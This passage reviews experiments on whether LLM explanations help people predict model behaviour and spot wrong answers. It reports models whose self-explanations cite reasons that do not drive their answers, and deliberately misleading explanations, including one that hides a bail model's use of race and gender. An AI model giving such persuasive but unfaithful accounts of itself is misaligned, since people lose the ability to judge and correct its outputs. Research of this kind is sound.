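Asking people to predict a model's answers avoids relying on their trust. This tests *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation of one output lets an observer predict the model's output on a changed input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues developed the test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, so a reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

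In the usual protocol, an observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related one. The observer then sees the model's explanation and predicts again. Researchers credit the explanation only with the improvement in accuracy, because many answers are easy to predict without it. Mayne and colleagues divide this improvement by the largest possible improvement to get the *normalized gain*. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the normalized gain is 30%.

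The related question has to be chosen carefully. Mayne and colleagues describe a case from the earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives their weights. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

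Published results range from large improvements to none. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran both phases with people as well as with language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using only language models as observers.

| Study | Observer | What the model was doing | Result with explanations |
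|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, first paper | 28 people | Answering yes-or-no questions on general knowledge | Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% |
| Hong and Roth, first paper | Two language models | The same | Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger observer and 31 for the weaker |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | Classifying patients, employees and others from short descriptions, and resolving moral dilemmas | Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5% |
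| Hong and Roth, second paper | One language model | Answering questions about a passage | Exact predictions rose by 18 to 24 points with reasoning text and by 3 to 4 with explanations written afterwards |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Students who checked outputs | Summarizing news and giving medical suggestions | 81% to 89% of the expected content appeared in summaries, and 51% to 59% in medical suggestions |
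| Karvonen and colleagues | Five language models | Behaving unexpectedly in real conversations | No improvement |

Only the first row reports people's predictions both with and without an explanation. In the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, students checked whether each item mentioned in an explanation appeared in the model's next output. This check measures whether the explanation was accurate, but not what a reader would have predicted.

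### The experiment with people

In Hong and Roth's experiment, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason. When shown explanations, they made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

Hong and Roth count this as evidence that explanations help people, but an improvement of two percentage points could easily be chance, and confidence rose far more than the accuracy would justify. Some of the extra confidence may come from answering the same question twice, since no group did so without an explanation. The result still resembles those of the experiments with charts and heatmaps, in which people's sense of understanding was a poor indicator of how well they predicted the model.

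Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations help when they state a criterion that the answer to the follow-up question depends on. For example, one explanation mentioned programs that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A participant applied this to a follow-up question about whether students are guaranteed lunch, and concluded that few are. Explanations helped less when the follow-up question changed a condition they had not discussed.

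Sometimes an explanation led people to change a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

### Why the results differ

Part of the reason is that the tasks differ. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a typical description listed about ten facts about a patient or employee, and the related description differed in at most two. If an explanation names the deciding facts, the observer can nearly tell from it what a change would do. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviors that had surprised another model, often in long and messy conversations. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses because the function's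 inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. A useful explanation of this mistake would have to mention the names, even though they seem irrelevant to how the function works. Karvonen and colleagues themselves suggest that the difference in tasks may explain why their result disagrees with the positive one.

Even on short descriptions, the explanations were much better for some subjects than others. Across the 18 models Mayne and colleagues tested, the normalized gain averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the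 model, led all five observers to a wrong prediction.

How much explanations can help an observer also depends on how well it predicts without them. In Hong and Roth's first paper, the stronger model predicted better without explanations and so improved less with them. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, and the new explanations helped weak observers predict that behavior but made strong observers' predictions worse. The explanations named specific changes that would supposedly alter the behavior, and were often wrong. A strong observer could apply these claims exactly, so false claims led it to worse predictions.

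Researchers could also make the same explanations look helpful or useless by their choice of follow-up questions. Hong and Roth gave people seven sets of these questions, produced by different methods. Explanations raised people's accuracy by six points on questions that added background facts, but lowered it by two on questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

Some improvements in prediction have little to do with the model being explained. In Hong and Roth's second paper, reasoning text by Meta's model Llama improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. In the paper's example of a successful prediction, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning text already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention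 that office, which nearly gives the answer away.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a higher normalized gain in every family of models, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes produced gains of 28% to 33%. The researchers take the difference as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine tenths of the gain didn't depend on such knowledge, since explanations from other models produced it too. An explanation can therefore be a fair guide to what a model will do even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

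The figures for news and medicine are harder to interpret because Limpijankit and colleagues had no phase without explanations. For example, some explanations for summaries included the point that a summary should cover the key event. Most news summaries do this anyway, so a reader might have predicted it without an explanation. The low medical figures are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo, which split the explanations into separate points for the students to check, did so correctly for only 57% of medical explanations, compared with 96% for news.

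Tools that read a model's internal state did no better in this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer three such tools, and none improved the observer's predictions. One tool was the natural language autoencoders that Šekrst and Geld criticized for identifying internal states without explaining them. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behavior. But when the edit did change the behavior, the descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

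### What a model observer can tell us about people

An explanation that improves a language model's predictions contains useful information, but people may be unable to find and apply it. In Hong and Roth's first paper, explanations raised the models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points on average and people's by two points. On the questions that people answered, a model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both had guessed at random.

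The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who saw only a subset of the questions and had to guess every time. The models first had to decide whether they had enough information to infer the answer, so an explanation could raise a model's score just by leading it to answer. In one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model got 40.5% right without explanations, which is below chance and suggests that declining to answer may have counted as a mistake.

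Models are better substitutes for people in simpler tasks. Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check whether particular points appeared in a text. It agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another on news, and somewhat less well on medicine. This supports using a model for the checking, but it doesn't justify assuming that the model predicts as a person would.

A negative result with model observers may not hold for people either, and only an experiment with people can show whether it does. The strongest observers that Karvonen and colleagues used could already predict a good deal from the conversation alone. A person who can predict less from it might learn something from an explanation that doesn't help such a model. People might also be less able to apply a detailed false claim, and so be misled less by it, or they might find it more convincing.

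Such an experiment also needs to record how confident people are, because an explanation that contains little useful information could still make them much more confident. A model's predictions can show the lack of information, but not the effect on people's confidence.

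## Experiments on whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

Someone deciding whether to accept an AI's answer needs an explanation that leads them to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They don't have to predict what the model would do in other cases, and the explanation need not be faithful. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people right and wrong AI answers and compare their decisions with and without an explanation.

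### Accepting more answers or telling them apart

An explanation can make people more willing to accept any answer, or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can separate these effects by measuring the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept, called the false acceptance rate. If both rise by the same amount, people have only become more accepting, but if the gap between them widens, people have become better at telling the answers apart.

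Overall accuracy can hide the difference between persuasive and informative explanations. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people judge each one with no explanation, a persuasive explanation or an informative one.

| What people see | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | False acceptance rate | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 8 | 40% | 72 |
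| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 11 | 55% | 81 |
| Informative explanation | 66 | 5 | 25% | 81 |

Both explanations raise the number of correct judgements from 72 to 81, but people accept more than twice as many wrong answers with the persuasive one. The persuasive explanation improves accuracy only because the AI is usually right, so accepting more of its answers leads to more correct judgements. If the AI were right half the time and people still accepted the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, the persuasive explanation would leave accuracy unchanged at 67.5%, while the informative one would raise it to about 79%. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong is therefore a good test of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it is less like everyday use, where people may have stopped expecting mistakes.

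### Experiments on ordinary predictions

According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often did not help people make better decisions than they made with the AI's answer alone. Explanations may still have changed which answers people accepted. If people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, the gains and losses could have roughly cancelled out, leaving an average effect near zero.

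Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found signs of this with written explanations. They had 320 people judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some also saw an explanation of the prediction that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

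Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, possibly because people found them overdone. The researchers had not planned to analyse right and wrong predictions separately, so the finding about wrong predictions needs confirming.

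An experiment on real applications to a social innovation challenge found a similar pattern. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 submissions without AI, with a language model's recommendation, or with a recommendation and its written rationale. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding a rationale made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions. Decisions counted as correct if they agreed with four human experts, who may have misjudged some submissions.

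### Exam problems that readers cannot solve

People who can solve a problem themselves don't need an explanation to judge the answer. Palod and colleagues therefore wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer. They took maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates online. Each of the 125 participants judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were right. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

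The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers with a different addition, which was either R1's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it. A different model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

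| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

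Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though more for right ones. Reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw it therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments for and against.

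The paper's separate table of accuracy measures gives slightly different false acceptance rates. Because half the answers were wrong, the rate equals 100% plus the share of right answers accepted, minus twice the accuracy. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.9% of right answers and judged 53.8% of all answers correctly, which gives a rate of about 53%. The same calculation gives 55% for reasoning text, 58% for one-sided explanations and 47% for arguments on both sides. Reasoning text therefore raised the rate by two points according to this table but left it unchanged according to the other.

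The researchers' main measure, which they call "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, people who saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, although the paper says that explanations increased false trust. This share can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, because it also depends on how many right answers they accept. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, they would accept about 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, which is four more wrong answers but a smaller share of everything they accepted.

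The false trust figure is useful for deciding how far to trust an answer that a colleague has accepted. An organisation that relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes needs the false acceptance rate instead, because false trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, false trust with a one-sided explanation would have been only 8%, even though people would still have missed 58% of the mistakes.

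The differences in false acceptance are too small for a study of this size to establish. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, with 25 people each judging four wrong answers. Even if those judgements were independent, two groups would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Compared with the answer alone, arguments on both sides lowered the rate by seven points and one-sided explanations raised it by four. The increases in acceptance of right answers, at 14 and 15 points, are only just large enough, and judgements by the same person are not really independent. The study's evidence that some explanations make people accept more answers is therefore stronger than its evidence that arguments on both sides help people catch mistakes.

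### Acting on a weak signal

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of reasoning texts, even though R1 had produced the reasoning texts while working out its answers and a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards.

People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the reasoning text helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that about 55% of the answers with a text rated helpful were right, compared with about 44% of the others. People thus acted as though finding a text helpful were a strong sign that the answer was right, when it was a weak one. Part of the gap in acceptance may arise because people rated the text after judging the answer, and may have called a text unhelpful because they had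 already rejected its conclusion.

Explanations also seemed to matter more to people who knew less. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of AI answers correctly with no explanation, slightly better than with any kind of explanation. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time with no explanation, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation and 58.9% with reasoning text. These groups are even smaller, and people sorted themselves into them, so the exact ranking of explanations within each group means little.

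### Why puzzles and legal reasoning gave different results

In the exam study, people could not check much of what they read. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used two tasks that differ in how easily a reader can check a written explanation against the problem. One used visual puzzles in which people pick which of eight shapes completes a pattern. The other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with the whole argument on the page. Each group of 20 students saw ten AI answers, four of them wrong.

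Cohen and colleagues counted how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one, which they call recovery. Someone who rejected the AI's shape but picked another wrong one did not count as a recovery, so the false acceptance rate cannot be calculated from recovery. The table gives recovery for the main comparisons. The accuracy for puzzles with a written explanation is calculated from the other two figures.

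| Task | What people saw with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Written explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Written explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
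| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 wrong answers, while people who read explanations recovered from 13 of 80. The two groups' overall accuracy differed by only 3.5 points. The recovery counts are small, and a test across all four groups that had AI help narrowly missed significance (p = .055).

The comparison also used two different models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and the answers shown with them, while DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, produced the probabilities and the answers shown with those. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to correct, so the experiment cannot show that replacing a fluent explanation with probabilities would help people catch the same model's mistakes.

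On the LSAT questions, explanations by ChatGPT-5 increased both agreement with right answers and recovery from wrong ones. People who saw these explanations reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60% for the AI alone, and were the only group to beat the AI. They were also more accurate than every other LSAT group, by a statistically significant margin. The evidence on recovery is less clear, because the paper prints the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, and one of them may be a copying error. Even with these explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

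Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations work better for the LSAT because the questions are also in words, whereas a reader has to translate a sentence about a puzzle back into shapes. Another likely reason is that readers can check each step of an LSAT explanation against the question, as with Claude's addition of 36 and 59. But ChatGPT-5 was also newer than the model that explained the puzzles and may have written better explanations, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered.

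### Questions about facts

With factual questions, a reader often can't check an explanation without looking something up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when statements in an explanation contradicted one another. The researchers then tested the effects of sources and contradictions in an experiment with 308 people.

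Participants answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Its answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included clickable sources. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model produced it.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People may have used the sources to check the answer, or the sources may have contained correct information that contradicted it.

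People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Contradictions are a useful sign for readers to look for, but only three of the experiment's 12 explanations of wrong answers contained one. The researchers used contradictions that the AI had happened to produce rather than adding them at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

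Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, as one would expect if Keil is right that people use the feeling of understanding to decide when to stop looking for information. Wrong answers are harder to discover without follow-up questions, because a chatbot's second answer may contradict its first and lead the user to notice the error.

### Do people read explanations that agree with them?

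Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many participants had not read the explanations closely. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts about the student mattered, shown by coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written text.

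In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation that told people to choose the incorrect option. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. They had little reason to read on, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI had agreed with their first choice. The result therefore doesn't show that 87% never read explanations.

Consistent with this, people spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one, after accounting for the type of explanation and other factors. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, close to the AI's 73%. People who decided quickly were no less accurate, perhaps because they were quick on easy cases.

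Skimming an explanation does more harm when the person and the AI make the same mistake. After the AI had agreed with them, participants switched to the other option less than 1% of the time. An explanation could show that the AI had relied on an irrelevant fact, but people who had made the same mistake would have less reason than others to look for this.

### Does confidence come from the answer or the explanation?

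People who see an explained answer may become more confident because of the answer itself rather than the explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how large this effect could be. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see advice from a language model that the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

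In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. Only one experiment measured confidence. Among people who earned nothing extra for accuracy, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When accuracy earned nothing extra, the share of correct answers was 27.5% for people without AI and 9.2% for people with it. Some people with AI must therefore have given up correct answers they would have reached without it.

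Low confidence among people who declined to answer might explain part of the difference in confidence, but not most of it. In that experiment, people with neither AI nor payment declined to answer only 17% of the time. Even if they reported zero confidence each time, the average for their other responses would have been about 36, less than half the figure for people with AI.

The model was told to answer briefly, so this 46-point rise did not require long explanations. But some replies included more than the answer. When asked what vehicle one character drives, the model wrongly named a Fiat 500 and added that the car was "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature". No group saw the same answers without such details, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra confidence came from the answers and how much from the details.

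Cohen and colleagues did separate the two in a smaller experiment and got a different result. The 27 students solved a puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing anything from the AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

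Here students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. The students had already chosen an answer when they saw the AI's, and seeing a different one may have made them doubt their own. The people with film questions often had no answer of their own to doubt. Confidence rose by only 0.2 points after the explanation, and some of that increase may have come from being asked to rate it a third time, since no comparison group gave a third rating without seeing an explanation.

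Other experiments found no effect of explanations on confidence. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people who saw an AI's answer were slightly more confident than people without AI, but found no evidence that adding an explanation raised confidence further. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment with about 200 people. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with no explanation, and 5.70 and 5.78 with the two kinds of explanation. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were more confident when they saw an explanation, sources or both.

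Explanation length may be one reason for the mixed results. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, especially when the explanations were longer. People in the neuroscience experiments also found longer explanations more satisfying.

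### Remedies

Showing people arguments both for and against an answer might make them less likely to accept it only because it sounds reasonable. The exam study's false acceptance rate was lowest, at 46.9%, when participants saw arguments on both sides, but the sample was too small to show that the arguments caused the reduction. The arguments may also make people doubt right answers. Participants accepted 67.7% of right answers with arguments on both sides and 75.0% with reasoning text. A model can usually argue against a right answer too, so the method helps only if the case against a wrong answer is noticeably stronger.

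An interface can ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues describe three earlier studies of this. Green and Chen (2019) found that it improved the decisions people made with an AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it along with two other designs meant to make people think, and found that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked them less. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), people who decided first agreed with the AI less often, which is an improvement only if the answers they reject are mainly wrong.

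Cohen and colleagues found that when students' first answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The difference held after the researchers accounted for whether the student and the AI were right. People who commit to an answer first may therefore defend it because they feel sure of it, even when the AI could have corrected them. Deciding first also doesn't help people catch mistakes they share with the AI.

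People respond to signs of how sure an AI is. In an experiment with 288 people, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that participants relied on an AI more when it displayed high confidence than when it displayed low confidence. In a fact-checking experiment with 68 people, *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) found that expressions of certainty in a model's rationale increased trust in the model and use of its advice, while expressions of uncertainty reduced both.

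Whether this helps depends on how well the displayed uncertainty matches the AI's mistakes. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. People who saw the probabilities recovered from wrong answers more often than people who saw only the answer, by 7.5 percentage points, but they agreed with right answers less often by the same amount. Their overall accuracy was slightly lower. They appear to have become more sceptical of the AI in general, without getting better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

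Even if an AI is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, a reader cannot tell from that number which of them are wrong. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but, for this reason, did not improve their decisions. To do better, a reader needs knowledge that the AI lacks, or an explanation that helps separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

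Steyvers and colleagues got better results by changing the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People then overestimated the model's accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The changed wording shows how confident the model is, which a fluent explanation might otherwise hide, but it can't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

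A program can also use the probabilities to decide when to ask a person. Cohen and colleagues tried a rule on the puzzle data that accepted the AI's answer when its most probable option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise used the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. However, they applied the rule to responses they already had, and nobody has yet tested it on new participants in this experiment.

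*Paying for accuracy.* Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people would be more careful if mistakes cost them money. In three of their experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, those with money at stake asked for it less often. In all three, the payments made people with AI more accurate. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%, still about half the 27% that people got right without the AI.

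## Experiments with empty, incorrect and deliberately misleading explanations

In most of the experiments on spotting wrong answers, researchers used whatever explanations a model produced and did not control their flaws. Other researchers have chosen the flaw in advance. Some wrote explanations with no content, some put errors into explanations of right answers, and some had a language model argue for false claims. How people respond depends heavily on whether they are in a position to see the flaw.

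### Explanations with no information in them

The idea of an empty explanation comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported in 1978, in which someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had only five pages, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, and 94% agreed when the person gave a real reason, being in a rush. When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference and only the real one helped, a result that popular accounts often leave out. People apparently paid attention to the reason once the favour was big enough to matter.

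*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested the same effect with an AI prototype that recommended food to 30 people. One group saw no explanation, one an empty explanation and one a real explanation. The empty explanation produced trust ratings similar to those for the real one, although participants needed no outside knowledge to see that it was empty. But with about ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. It also measured trust in advice about meals, where the stakes are closer to those of copying five pages than 20.

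### Wrong explanations of right answers

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to name the birds in 12 photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six of the birds. Half of the explanations for its right answers were correct, as were half of those for its wrong answers. Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can only compare correct explanations with incorrect ones.

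About half of the participants read a sentence describing the bird. Morrison and colleagues counted the sentence as incorrect if it misdescribed the species the AI had named, for example by giving a cerulean warbler a grey head. The other participants saw the three photographs that the AI found most similar, without species names. The photographs counted as incorrect if at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named. An explanation therefore counted as correct if it fitted the AI's answer, even if it didn't reflect how the AI reached that answer.

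A test at the start sorted participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. The paper's figures imply that the non-experts could name fewer than one bird in ten on their own, so they mostly accepted the AI's answers. With correct explanations they got 49% right, almost the same as the AI's own 50%. With incorrect explanations they got 43% right when the explanations were sentences and 37% when they were photographs.

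The photographs did harm because people noticed something was wrong with them. When the AI was right and the non-expert had started with a wrong answer, mismatched photographs made them 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer. With sentences, the difference was three points, which could easily be chance. Anyone can see that three birds look different from one another, but recognizing that a grey head is wrong takes some knowledge. Non-experts who spotted a bad explanation wrongly concluded that the answer was bad too.

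Experts were misled more often by photographs that matched the AI's answer than by photographs that didn't. When an expert had been right and the AI was wrong, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time with mismatched photographs but only 29% of the time with matching ones. Some mismatched photographs showed the correct species. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of the photographs it found most similar showed Tennessee warblers.

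Morrison and colleagues also varied the wording of the explanations, using "definitely" or "clearly" in some and "might be" or "appears to be" in others. The wording had no measurable effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found a similar reaction among people checking pictures of chocolate for faults. When the AI correctly reported a fault but highlighted a spot with nothing wrong, people made errors 29.3% of the time. They seem to have taken the empty spot as evidence that the chocolate was fine. The error rate was higher, at 43.1%, when an AI without highlights missed the fault. According to the paper, misplaced highlights can be worse than none if the AI is usually right.

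Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) paired correct advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles. The explanations still influenced people, even though a reader can in principle check everything in such a puzzle. The researchers call this an "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI).

### Harm that outlasts the AI's help

A wrong explanation of a right answer can affect later decisions too, because it can teach the reader a false rule that they may keep using without the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 160 people in the United States who learned to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart.

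Participants classified six buildings on their own, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six more on their own. Of the four groups of 40, one had no AI, one saw only the AI's label, one saw the label with a correct explanation, and one saw the label with an incorrect explanation. The labels were always correct.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones mentioned features that were visible in the picture but did not belong to the style on the label. Participants could not have found the mistake by looking more closely at the building, but they could have found it by clicking a button that opened a short description of each style.

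Incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy while they had the AI's help, even though copying the label would have given them a perfect score. The explanations also lowered accuracy on the last six buildings, when people worked without that help. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and those who had read incorrect explanations gave worse descriptions. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

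The group with incorrect explanations had seen 12 correctly labelled buildings, just like the group that saw only labels, so they could have ignored the text and learned from the examples. A loan officer could be in the same position. The officer might read for months that income decided cases when the repayment record actually did, and see no reason to doubt this because the decisions are good.

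The experiment probably overstates how fast this would happen. Every explanation in that group was wrong, whereas a real tool would get some right, so its users would see a less consistent pattern. The unaided test also followed immediately and had only six pictures, so it does not show how long the damage lasts. But the result fits with earlier work by Vicente and Matute. According to Spitzer and colleagues, that work found that people who had used an AI that made mistakes in medical diagnosis later made the same mistakes themselves.

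### A biased model with a respectable explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How Do I Fool You?"*, ran one of the first experiments with explanations designed to mislead. They showed people with a background in law and criminal justice explanations of a model that made bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which participants considered unacceptable. Participants were more willing to trust the model when the explanation mentioned only acceptable features than when it revealed the use of race and gender.

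The participants could not have checked the explanations against the model, because they had no access to it. They knew from their legal training which features a bail decision should not use, but they could not tell which ones this model used. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its explanations came from a fixed template of features. Language models can instead adapt an explanation to the case in ordinary prose, as Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) point out in *When AI Persuades*.

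### Arguing for false headlines

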